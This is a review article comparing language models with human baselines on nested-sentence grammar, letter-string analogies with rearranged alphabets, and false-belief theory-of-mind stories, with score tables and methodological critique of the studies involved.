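| Practice | 40 sentences before each of two sessions, including nested ones | None |
| Feedback | After each of 540 sentences | None |
| Task | Judge whether a sentence is correct | Give the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one |
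| Language | Italian | English |

The scoring differed too. The students' error rate was the share of wrong verbs they missed, so a student who answered "incorrect" whenever a sentence was confusing would have scored well.

### What a few examples changed

In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2024), Lampinen prepared the models by including either two or eight example sentences in each prompt. The models were two versions of Chinchilla, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (a network's adjustable settings). According to Lappin, two examples were enough for the smaller model to match people, and to beat them on the more complex nested sentences. The larger model beat people on almost every nested structure. Both improved significantly with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models did well even on deeper nesting than the students had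 seen.

Chinchilla was much larger than GPT-2, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference from the 2022 results. The improvement from using eight examples instead of two is better evidence that the prompt matters, because the model stayed the same.

*Language Models as Models of Language* reports that Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that they were near chance on the first few difficult sentences, even after the practice block. The students may therefore have learned to handle these sentences during the experiment, which gave feedback after each one. A few early answers per person are weak evidence, but they undermine the idea that people arrived with a reliable ability that the models lacked.

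### Could the examples have taught the task?

A model given examples may learn the skill from them, so the test no longer measures what the model could do without them. This is a serious possibility, since Davinci-003 seems to have learned the formulas for reflection puzzles from solved examples in its prompt. But the students had far more practice than the models, so their scores are open to the same doubt. The problem therefore doesn't justify going back to comparing trained people with unprepared models.

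A better control would use examples that show how to answer but contain no nested sentences. If a model does well after these examples, it only needed to know what the task was. If it does well only after nested examples, it probably learned something about nesting from the prompt. People could get the same two kinds of practice.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) came close to this design in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. They asked comprehension questions about seven difficult sentence types, and the examples in their prompts included none of the seven. On doubly nested sentences, people answered 32.3% correctly, GPT-4.1 90%, GPT-5 98% and one small DeepSeek model 25%. Strong models therefore don't need nested examples to understand such sentences. The study had no condition with nested examples, so it can't show how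 much these would have helped the weaker models.

This time the conditions favoured the models. People saw one word every half second, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer before the software marked them wrong. The models had access to the whole sentence throughout. Lappin describes a proposal by Oh and Linzen that models now beat people on many language tasks because they have this access to earlier words. Since people read under these limits, the 32.3% is weak evidence of how well they understand a nested sentence on a page.

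Models had more trouble with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation. For example, after reading "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the reader is asked whether the man hunted the deer. The expected answer is no, because the deer is the subject of "ran", though a reader might still reasonably guess that he was hunting it. People gave the expected answer 13.3% of the time, while GPT-5 gave it 32% of the time with low reasoning effort and 87% with high effort. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested sentences mainly strain memory, which models have plenty of, whereas garden-path sentences require a reader to discard an interpretation.

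Models can also answer questions about nested sentences by guessing who would normally do what. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests for this by comparing plausible sentences with implausible ones such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". With six levels of nesting and no extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 80.9% of the easiest questions correctly for plausible sentences but only 43.0% for implausible ones. With extended reasoning, it scored 94.6% and 91.9%. Much of its success without extended reasoning therefore depended on meaning, but it could usually follow the structure when allowed to reason at length.

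### Competence and performance

Centre-embedding is also a standard example of the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965. Most people get lost in a doubly nested sentence. The usual explanation is that they know the grammar but run out of memory while applying it.

In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish performance from competence, as *Agentic Large Language Models* notes. Performance can overstate or understate competence. In Millière and Rathkopf's examples, a student who cheats performs well without competence, and an anxious student who knows the material performs badly. They complain that researchers readily suspect that a model's performance overstates its competence but seldom consider that it might understate it.

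A model can contain a good method and still fail because another process interferes. Millière and Rathkopf cite small networks that learned a general way to do modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. The networks had earlier memorised some answers, and this memorisation kept disrupting their performance on new sums until further training removed it.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) uses the same distinction to argue that models are poor theories of human language. People find each extra level of nesting harder, and they can recognise a sentence as correct but unlikely, or as likely but wrong ("The keys to the cabinet is on the table"). The paper argues that current models don't explain this pattern well. GPT-5's near-perfect score on sentences that most people misunderstood fits that view. But the models that Madhusudan and colleagues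 tested without extended reasoning got gradually worse with depth, from about 80% at one level of nesting to between 24% and 52% at six. This decline may have a different cause from the human one.

### Easier ways to ask

If a failure might come from how a question is asked, researchers can ask it in two ways and compare the results. Developmental psychologists do this with children. Infants of six to nine months look towards an object when they hear its name, long before they can say the word. An experimenter who accepted only spoken answers would wrongly conclude that they knew no words.

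Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, applied this idea to 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They tested four skills, each in a more demanding and a less demanding way, and predicted that the extra demands would reduce smaller models' performance more.

| Skill | More demanding | Less demanding | Larger cost for smaller models? |
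|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a pattern of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers | Yes (p = 0.009) |
| Solve reflection puzzles | Write the answer | Compare the right answer with the tempting one | Not significant |
| Predict the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly | Yes (p = 0.005) |
| Recognise correct grammar | Ask which of two sentences is better | Compare the two sentences' probabilities | Yes (p = 0.046) |

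For every skill except word prediction, they measured the cost as a difference in log odds. If p is the share of correct answers, then:

$$\text{log odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, rising from 50% to 73% counts as much as rising from 88% to 95%, so a gap doesn't shrink just because both scores are near the top. For word prediction, they compared the log probabilities that the model assigned to the right word.

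Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during its training. They followed two skills, digit patterns and word prediction, and detected both earlier with the less demanding method. A researcher who used only the more demanding method might therefore think that the skills appeared later than they did.

Guessing could explain part of the result for digit patterns. A model that can't do the task will sometimes pick the right answer from a list but will almost never write it by luck. Weak models would then show a large gap between the two formats even if writing an answer were no harder. The grammar test avoids this problem because guessing scores 50% with either method, but its p-value only just meets the usual threshold of 0.05. Word prediction gives the best support, since neither method offers a list to guess from. None of the 13 models was trained to follow instructions,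 so explicit questions probably lower scores less for current chatbots.

Making a test less demanding means removing the need for skills it isn't meant to measure, which is different from simply making it easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but handling them is part of arithmetic, whereas turning the sums into stories also tests reading. Letter puzzles that use a rearranged alphabet may similarly add a need for counting. In the nested-sentence test by Madhusudan and colleagues, one question about "The dog that the mailman startled barked" was "What is the consequence of the dog's involvement?", and the expected answer was "none". Without extended reasoning, models got fewer than a quarter of such questions right, but the odd wording may have been as much of an obstacle as the grammar.

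### What a human baseline needs

Readers can spot unequal conditions only if researchers report them, and many don't. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports for 101 tests that ask models about images. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of those 49, one gave the time limit for its human participants, and one gave the screen resolution. Reporting may be better or worse for tests of written reasoning, but time limits matter there too, as the five-second limit on nested sentences shows.

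*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, covers many of the missing details. Developers should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they could use. They must also report any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. These rules would have made the mismatch in the nested-sentence studies easy to see, but would not have corrected it.

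The number of participants matters most when researchers draw conclusions from the pattern of human scores. Madhusudan and colleagues found that people scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% on plausible sentences with one to four levels of nesting, and contrasted this uneven pattern with the models' steady decline. But each figure comes from three volunteers who answered six questions about a single sentence. One volunteer who misunderstood everything could lower a score by 33 points, and one unusually confusing sentence could produce the dip at level three. The human baseline for SimpleBench, a set of trick questions, also comes from only nine people.

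Pay and effort are harder to match. The Italian students took part for course credit and sat through two sessions of about 45 minutes, long enough for attention to lapse. Amouyal and colleagues paid each person 30p for a task that took under two minutes. Each participant answered one experimental question after two practice items, and ten people saw each sentence and question. This design limits fatigue and prevents the learning across dozens of similar sentences that may have raised the Italian students' scores.

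## Letter-string analogies with rearranged alphabets

Researchers have also disagreed about whether models that fail letter puzzles are failing at analogy or only at counting. In the simplest puzzle, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m, because e comes after d and m comes after l. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these letter-string analogies in the 1980s to study how people notice that two things share a structure even when they look different.

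The puzzles have no strictly correct answer. Someone could decide that the rule is "replace the last letter with e" and answer i j k e. Researchers usually mark that wrong, because most people prefer the more abstract rule.

A model might do well only because it has seen the alphabet in its usual order so many times. To test this, researchers give the solver a rearranged alphabet, such as one that starts with these 13 letters:

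x y l k w b f z t n j r q

Suppose x y l k changes to x y l w, and the solver must change t n j r in the same way. In this alphabet w comes right after k, so the rule is the same as before. The letter after r is q, so the answer is t n j q. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would answer t n j s.

The studies below all draw on the same six kinds of change, apart from one with children that used simpler rules:

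| Change | Ordinary alphabet | Rearranged alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | a b c d → a b c d e | x y l k → x y l k w |
| Next letter | a b c d → a b c e | x y l k → x y l w |
| Previous letter | b c d e → a c d e | y l k w → x l k w |
| Remove a repeat | a b b c d e → a b c d e | x y y l k w → x y l k w |
| Fix | a b c w e → a b c d e | x y l r w → x y l k w |
| Sort | a d c b e → a b c d e | x k l y w → x y l k w |

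### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 and 57 students letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 matched or beat the students' average on most types of puzzle. Overall, its odds of a right answer were 1.76 times theirs, so if the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right 64% of the time.

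Some puzzles added twists, such as applying the rule to numbers (1 2 3 4 becomes 1 2 3 5) or to doubled letters (i i j j k k l l becomes i i j j k k m m). Each extra twist lowered the scores of both GPT-3 and the students, and the puzzle types that were hard for one tended to be hard for the other (a correlation of 0.7). The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had picked up a general ability to reason by analogy without any training on the task.

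Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have learned from web pages that discuss puzzles like these. They introduced the rearranged alphabet used above and also tried steps of two letters, so that x y l k became x y l b. On these problems, GPT-3 got fewer than 10% right for four of the six types. The exceptions were removing a repeat and sorting, which don't require the solver to produce a new letter.

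Hodel and West showed these results to Webb before testing any people. He expected people to find the new puzzles much harder too, but the 121 students who took part did about as well on them as on the original puzzles.

### Twenty-eight alphabets

A single rearranged alphabet might be unusually hard for a model, so Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 28, seven each with 2, 5, 10 and 20 letters out of place. They also made nine alphabets of symbols, two with 10 symbols and seven with 15. They recruited 263 adults online, excluded four who failed attention checks, and gave each participant 14 puzzles. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered hundreds of puzzles for each number of moved letters, without writing out any reasoning.

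On puzzles with no twists, people's accuracy hardly changed with the kind of alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell when the alphabet changed, and fell furthest with symbols. With one or two twists, changing the alphabet still reduced the models' accuracy more than people's, but the difference was smaller, and people also did much worse when a twist was combined with symbols. With three twists, both people and models did poorly with every alphabet.

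These are the average scores over all the alphabets:

| | No twists | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because nobody solved symbol puzzles with two or three twists, and GPT-3 had none with one twist either.

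The gap between people and GPT-4 shrank from 30 points on puzzles with no twists to under 7 on puzzles with three. This is partly because low scores leave less room for a gap, but people's relative odds of a right answer also fell, from 3.7 times GPT-4's to about 1.5 times. People's advantage in handling an unfamiliar alphabet therefore shows up mainly on puzzles they find easy. On the hardest puzzles, their accuracy was already too low to fall much further.

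### Matrices and stories

Lewis and Mitchell altered two other tests from the original study. One was the digit matrix, in which the solver works out the missing entry in a grid. If the rows are 2 3 4, then 3 4 5, then 4 5 and a blank, the answer is 6. The blank had always been in the bottom right corner, so they moved it to other positions. In another version they replaced the digits with symbols, leaving out the puzzles that depend on digits going up or down. They gave the matrices to 301 people.

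| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

When asked where the blank was, GPT-4 answered correctly for all nine positions, so it hadn't misread the grid. An inability to count letters can't explain this drop either. The drop might come from a different extra demand. When the blank is at the end, a model can answer by continuing the text, as it was trained to do, but it can't when the blank is elsewhere. The symbol results show that the models could handle unfamiliar characters when the characters' order didn't matter.

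The stories came from an older psychology experiment. In one, a mule sees some pears that look rotten, wants to check, can't reach them and is disappointed. The solver then reads two stories about a girl in a record shop. In the correct story, she suspects that the records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but can't afford them. In the incorrect story, she wants the records, can't afford them, and decides that they're probably boring.

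GPT-4 chose correctly for all 18 stories when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. The 240 people included in the analysis were right 78% of the time in both orders. When the researchers reworded the right answer to look less like the original story, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance. The order effect is a little more convincing, because GPT-4 also did better in the original study when the right answer came first, with 16 correct compared with 11 when it came second.

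### The counting reply

Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who invented the original test, responded to Hodel and West and to a first, shorter paper by Lewis and Mitchell, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), they argued that a rearranged alphabet forces the solver to convert letters into positions by counting along a list, which language models were known to do badly. If counting was the obstacle, the low scores reflected an auxiliary task demand rather than a lack of analogical reasoning.

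They tested this using Hodel and West's alphabet and a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Some puzzles had steps of one letter and some had steps of two.

| | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| People, six puzzles each | 99 people | 97 people |
| GPT-4 | 300 puzzles | 300 puzzles |
| GPT-4 with code | 60 puzzles | 60 puzzles |

GPT-4 alone did much worse than people. With code, it got 70 of its 120 puzzles right (58%), which was not significantly different from the human result (P = 0.496). This doesn't prove the two were equally accurate, because with only 120 puzzles the model's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 67%. The journal version, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), gives P = 0.92.

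Two further tests in the journal version make it much clearer that the code caused the improvement. GPT-4 alone scored 21.7%, and the version with code scored 22.5% when told not to use the code. Asking GPT-4 to write out its reasoning helped somewhat, but it still scored below both people and the version with code. Hodel and West's puzzles were online before the training cutoff for this version of GPT-4, so the puzzles may have been in its training data. The preprint also reports a test with a new alphabet, on which GPT-4 with code did equally well.

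The researchers also argued that the model's mistakes had become more like people's. In the preprint, 46% of its errors followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data. In the journal version, the model's share is 38%. An example of an alternative rule arises when x k l y w changes to x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but a solver could reasonably conclude that the second and fourth letters were swapped.

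The preprint's error counts show where the alternative rules came from:

| Change | Right, out of 20 | Wrong, but followed a valid alternative rule |
|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 19 | 0 |
| Remove a repeat | 18 | 1 |
| Previous letter | 16 | 0 |
| Extend | 11 | 0 |
| Sort | 6 | 6 |
| Fix | 0 | 16 |

All but one came from two kinds of puzzle, so the overall share depends heavily on the mix of puzzles. The people Lewis and Mitchell tested had a different mix. The match between 46% or 38% and 39% is therefore weak evidence about whether the model and people make mistakes for the same reasons.

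The extend puzzles support the counting explanation. GPT-4 got nine of the ten puzzles with two-letter steps wrong. In those nine, it assumed the step was one letter and didn't use code to measure it. In the tenth, it measured the step and answered correctly.

### Looking up a letter and noticing a rule

Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles don't require counting. To solve the example at the start of this section, a solver only needs to find r in the printed alphabet and read the letter after it, without knowing that r is the twelfth letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had explicitly kept arithmetic out of the puzzles when they developed them.

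Lewis and Mitchell had also checked whether the models could do this looking up. They gave each model an alphabet and asked which letter came after, or before, a given one. These are the scores when at least one of the two letters was out of its usual place:

| | Letter after | Letter before |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 97% |

GPT-4 was also perfect with symbols. Trouble with looking up letters might explain some of the older models' errors, but hardly any of GPT-4's.

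In a different check, Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the rearranged alphabet, using distances of at most two in either direction. GPT-4 was right 10.8% of the time, less often than if it had picked at random from those distances.

The two checks test different parts of the puzzle. To get from x y l k → x y l w to t n j q, a solver must first notice that w comes right after k, and then find the letter that comes right after r. Lewis and Mitchell's question tests the second part, because it gives the model the relation to use. The distance question is closer to the first part, where the model has to work out the relation itself, but it also requires a number that the puzzle doesn't.

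Lewis and Mitchell have the better argument for steps of one letter. The letters k and w are next to each other in the prompt, and seeing that one follows the other is an essential part of what the puzzle is meant to test, so it shouldn't be dismissed as counting. The counting explanation is more plausible for steps of two letters, but most of Lewis and Mitchell's puzzles used steps of one, and GPT-4 still did much worse than people.

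### Children and secret codes

*Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) also separates looking up a letter from noticing a rule. The study tested 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models. The children, adults and models all worked on five short puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, then the same kinds of puzzle in the Greek alphabet and in a list of symbols. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were "secret code" letters.

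| | Ordinary | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Three of the four models scored higher than the children in the ordinary alphabet, but all four scored lower than the children with symbols. Children and adults did no worse with unfamiliar characters. Practice may have helped them, because the same rules appeared in the same order each time, but the models also had access to their earlier puzzles and answers.

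The researchers then asked the models directly which character came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, although its puzzle score had fallen from 68% to 46%. GPT-4o did well in the ordinary and Greek alphabets, although its puzzle score had dropped by 22 points between them. The models could generally name the previous symbol when asked, except for Llama, which struggled to look up symbols. But all four had trouble when they had to infer the "previous letter" rule from an example and apply it to symbols, even in puzzles that involved no other rule.

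The models in this study could write no more than ten tokens per answer, while children could take their time, so the results may understate how well the models would do if they could write out their steps.

Children and adults almost never gave literal answers, such as changing g h to g c c because a b had changed to a c c, but 5% to 21% of the models' answers were literal. In Lewis and Mitchell's study, by contrast, people's errors followed an alternative rule more often (39%) than those of GPT-4 (22%) or GPT-3 (6%). The puzzles in the study with children were shorter and simpler, which is another reason not to read much into a matching percentage across the two studies.

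### What the code replaces

If counting is a side issue, letting the model use code should leave the analogy for it to solve. In one of the puzzles from the dispute, b f z t changes to b f z n, and the solver must change p d i c. Replacing each letter by its position gives:

$$6\;7\;8\;9 \rightarrow 6\;7\;8\;10 \qquad 21\;22\;23\;24 \rightarrow\; ?$$

The last number must be 25. The rearranged alphabet ends in p d i c s e, so its 25th letter is s and the answer is p d i s. Numbering the letters replaces the alphabet's unfamiliar order with ordinary counting order.

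Psychologists consider this kind of conversion part of analogical reasoning. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025) lists five processes: retrieving a similar case from memory, mapping its parts onto the new one, abstracting what they share, encoding the result in memory, and re-representation, or redescribing one or both cases so that they match better. Webb and colleagues themselves recommended letter strings in 2022 as a good test of re-representation. By that standard, the code performs part of the reasoning that the puzzle was supposed to measure.

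They answer that people also solve hard problems by turning them into familiar ones, and that nobody told GPT-4 to convert the letters. Both points are fair, and deciding to use numbers is a real step towards the solution. But the claim that GPT-4 used code only to convert letters into positions doesn't fit the worked example in their preprint. GPT-4 found the rule from the numbers by itself, but the code it wrote also applied that rule, adding two to the last position and putting together the answer.

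The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 could solve unfamiliar analogies by using a tool to convert them into familiar ones. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could work out what "next" means in a new alphabet without a tool, as most people in these studies could. A narrower test would print each letter's position below it, for both people and models, and allow no code. If GPT-4 still did worse than people, counting could not be the main obstacle.

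### The 2026 retest

Newer models can do much better on these puzzles. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave each of five models 1,200 puzzles from the set used in the counting reply, half with steps of one letter and half with steps of two.

| | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
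| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the earlier human score of 51.5% for steps of two. That score comes from the 97 online participants in the counting study, who earned $3 for up to ten minutes' work. Long and colleagues tested no new people and treat the score only as a rough reference.

Long and colleagues don't mention giving the models a code tool. If the models had none, GPT-5.4's scores show that a model can now handle a rearranged alphabet without one. Its performance also depended on effort, falling to 89.3% on the one-step puzzles at the lowest setting. These results don't establish why GPT-4 failed, because a model that reasons at length can write out the alphabet and count along it or try several rules, and either would raise its score.

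Fixing a sequence was often the hardest task. With steps of two, Qwen got 3% of these puzzles right, GLM 7% and Kimi 48%. Long and colleagues suggest that models may struggle to spot and repair a letter that is out of order. The scoring may also have contributed, because it accepted only one answer to each puzzle. Two years earlier, GPT-4 with code had scored zero on this task, although 16 of its 20 answers followed a valid rule. Nobody has reported how many of the newer models' answers followed a valid rule.

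All the puzzles used the same rearranged alphabet, Hodel and West's, which has been online since 2023. Some of the models may have trained on puzzles that use it, and the retest didn't include a new alphabet to check for this. Lewis and Mitchell's 28 alphabets and their symbols would be a harder test of whether GPT-5.4 can do what the children did.

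## False-belief stories with small changes

Researchers also give language models a test that psychologists devised to check whether children understand that other people can be wrong. In one version, a bag is full of popcorn, but its label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. The model has to say what Sam thinks is in the bag.

The reader knows the bag holds popcorn, but Sam has only read the label, so she thinks it holds chocolate. A reader who says Sam believes it holds popcorn has confused their own knowledge with hers. Psychologists call the ability to track what others know, believe and want "theory of mind". According to Keller and Eisenmann, children develop it between the ages of four and six.

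Now suppose the bag is clear plastic. Sam can see the popcorn, so she thinks the bag holds popcorn, despite the label. This one change reverses the right answer, so a solver that has only learned that characters in such stories believe the label will get it wrong.

In the other classic story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes home, he will look in the basket, because he doesn't know Mark moved the cat.

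### Forty tasks with controls

Kosinski (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models on 40 new tasks, half about mislabelled containers and half about moves. An assistant who didn't know the study's hypothesis wrote them. Each task has a false-belief story and three true-belief controls, which are nearly identical stories in which the character ends up with a correct belief:

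| False-belief story | Control 1 | Control 2 | Control 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam reads a wrong label | She looks inside first | The label is correct | Her cousin tells her what is inside, and she believes him |
| John misses the cat's move | He watches it | Mark phones to tell him about it | Mark puts the cat back in the basket |

A model that assumes the character must be wrong fails the controls. Each of the four stories has a reversed version, with popcorn and chocolate (or basket and box) swapped. Each version has two prompts, one about the facts and one about the character's belief. A model solves a task only if it gets all 16 prompts right.

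ChatGPT-4 solved 90% of the tasks about containers and 60% of those about moves, or 75% overall. Davinci-003, the GPT-3 model that fell for most reflection puzzles, solved 20%. It had solved 90% in the first version of the study, which had no controls. Rewriting the stories lowered its score to 60%, and adding controls lowered it to 20%.

The strict scoring exaggerates the gap between the two models. If errors were independent, a model that answered 90% of prompts correctly would solve 19% of tasks (0.9¹⁶), and one that answered 98% correctly would solve 72%. Davinci-003 may therefore have answered most individual prompts correctly.

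Kosinski compares ChatGPT-4's score of 75% with the performance of six-year-olds. The children's figure comes from an analysis of 178 earlier studies, which used different stories and usually scored them less strictly, so the comparison is rough and the figure isn't a human baseline for these tasks.

### Eight alterations

The first version, from February 2023, reported that Davinci-003 performed at the level of nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, responded the same month by changing the popcorn story and the cat story in four ways each. The table shows the probability Davinci-003 assigned to the answer that was correct in the original story.

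| Change | The character should now think | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate, 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing in particular | Chocolate, 98% |
| A friend told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes her friend | Popcorn | Chocolate, 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate, 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | New place | Old place, 94% |
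| The cat sits on the containers, and John looks around the room | New place | Old place, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat | New place | Old place, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | New place | Old place, 99% |

The model's answers could also depend on trivial details of the prompt. When the transparent-bag story ended with "She loves eating" instead of "She believes that the bag is full of", the model favoured popcorn, at 58%. An accidental extra space in the prompt made it favour chocolate.

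Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that gets a hundred multiplication problems like 5 × 5 right and then fails completely on 213 × 261 would score 99% on average, but the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers and never learned to multiply.

Kosinski replies that eight examples based on two stories can't show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the transparent versions because it doesn't understand transparency. The first point is fair, but the multiplication argument doesn't depend on how often the model fails. A single failure can be revealing if it isn't a random slip, and most of these weren't, since the model gave the wrong answers probabilities above 90%. The second point is stronger, because the argument works only if the altered story requires only the skill being tested. But a failure to understand transparency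 can't explain why the model predicted that Sam would believe a false label she had written herself.

Some of the failures soon disappeared. ChatGPT-4 answered "popcorn" 99.6% of the time in the control where Sam's cousin tells her about the popcorn. That control is almost the same as the version with the trusted friend.

### Seeing and recognising

The transparent container remained difficult for GPT-4. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) looked for the reason by spelling out one step of the inference at a time. In one of their 14 stories, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labeled "jam" and is delighted. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

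| Version | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20% |
| It is transparent, and anyone can see inside | 20% |
| Anna also looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so Kosinski's suggestion doesn't seem to be the explanation, at least for GPT-4. The largest improvement came from saying that Anna recognised the contents. Saying that she recognised the label helped less, though the wording and length were almost identical, so the extra sentence itself can't be the main cause.

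Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacked the commonsense knowledge that people recognise what they see. Keller and Eisenmann likewise attribute many of these errors to a weak grasp of the physical world rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. But working out what people know from what they can see is a central part of theory of mind, and telling the model that Anna recognises the ice cream removes that step. In the experiment, GPT-4 could usually draw the right conclusion from a character's knowledge when the story stated it, but often couldn't work out what the character knew.

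### How people did

Ullman assumed the alterations wouldn't matter to anyone with a theory of mind, but didn't test people. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people. The GPT models did poorly, as expected, but people also failed on half of the alterations, so only the other half can count against the models. The study doesn't show why people failed. They may have followed the familiar script or overlooked a physical detail such as transparency.

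The altered stories were a side experiment in a study of 1,907 people. In the main part, 250 people and three models took five kinds of test: false-belief stories, irony, hints (such as "It's a bit hot in here" as a request to open a window), "strange stories" about behaviour such as lying and bluffing, and faux pas (remarks that hurt someone because the speaker doesn't know enough). The table compares each model with people.

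| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | Equal | Worse |
| Strange stories | Better | Equal | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

Humans and language models both scored close to perfect on the false-belief stories. Most of the tests had already been published, so the researchers also wrote new items, and GPT-4 did about as well on those.

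The faux pas results reversed the usual order of the models. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round, calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but often answered that it was unclear from the story what Lisa knew.

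Strachan and colleagues then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 got every story right. It could already make the inference but had not committed to it. The researchers suspect that training meant to stop the model from making things up also made its answers too cautious here, though they didn't test this. The caution is also defensible, because the story leaves out what Lisa knew.

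A model that always answers "she didn't know" would get a perfect score on both versions of the question. To test for this, the researchers wrote new stories in which the remark suggested that the speaker didn't know, that she did, or neither, and gave them to the models and 900 more people. GPT-4's answers shifted with the story in the same direction as people's, although in the neutral stories it gave unsure answers far more often than people did (42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303). Llama 2 answered much the same way whether the remark suggested knowledge or neither, and in every version it reported that somebody had said something offensive. Its high score on the original test probably came from answering "she didn't know" by default.

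### New alterations for reasoning models

Ullman's stories have been online since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (January 2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn wrote new stories based on the same eight changes and reported results for seven of them, with two questions each. A model got one point for a correct answer with a correct explanation, and half a point if it came close or corrected itself when asked why.

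In two of the stories, a flower moves while its owner, Adu, is out, and he could see it in its new place when he returns. The table separates these two stories from the rest.

| | Visible flower, out of 4 | Other stories, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude with reasoning | 0 | 10 |
| Claude without reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 9 |
| Grok 3 mini | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-5, high effort | 1 | 8.5 |

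One of the other stories described a see-through shoe box full of toys and labelled "nike shoes". Claude with reasoning, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 answered both questions about this story correctly, so some models now pass at least one test with a transparent container.

De Haan and colleagues suggest that the flower stories are hard because the solver has to picture the room. A simpler explanation is that the expected answer isn't clearly right. In one story, Adu leaves the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. In Ullman's version, John looks around the room. In the new version, Adu enters without knowing what happened while he was away, and there is no mention of him looking around. A reader might reasonably expect him to go to the chest first. The study had no human participants, so it didn't test whether people read it that way.

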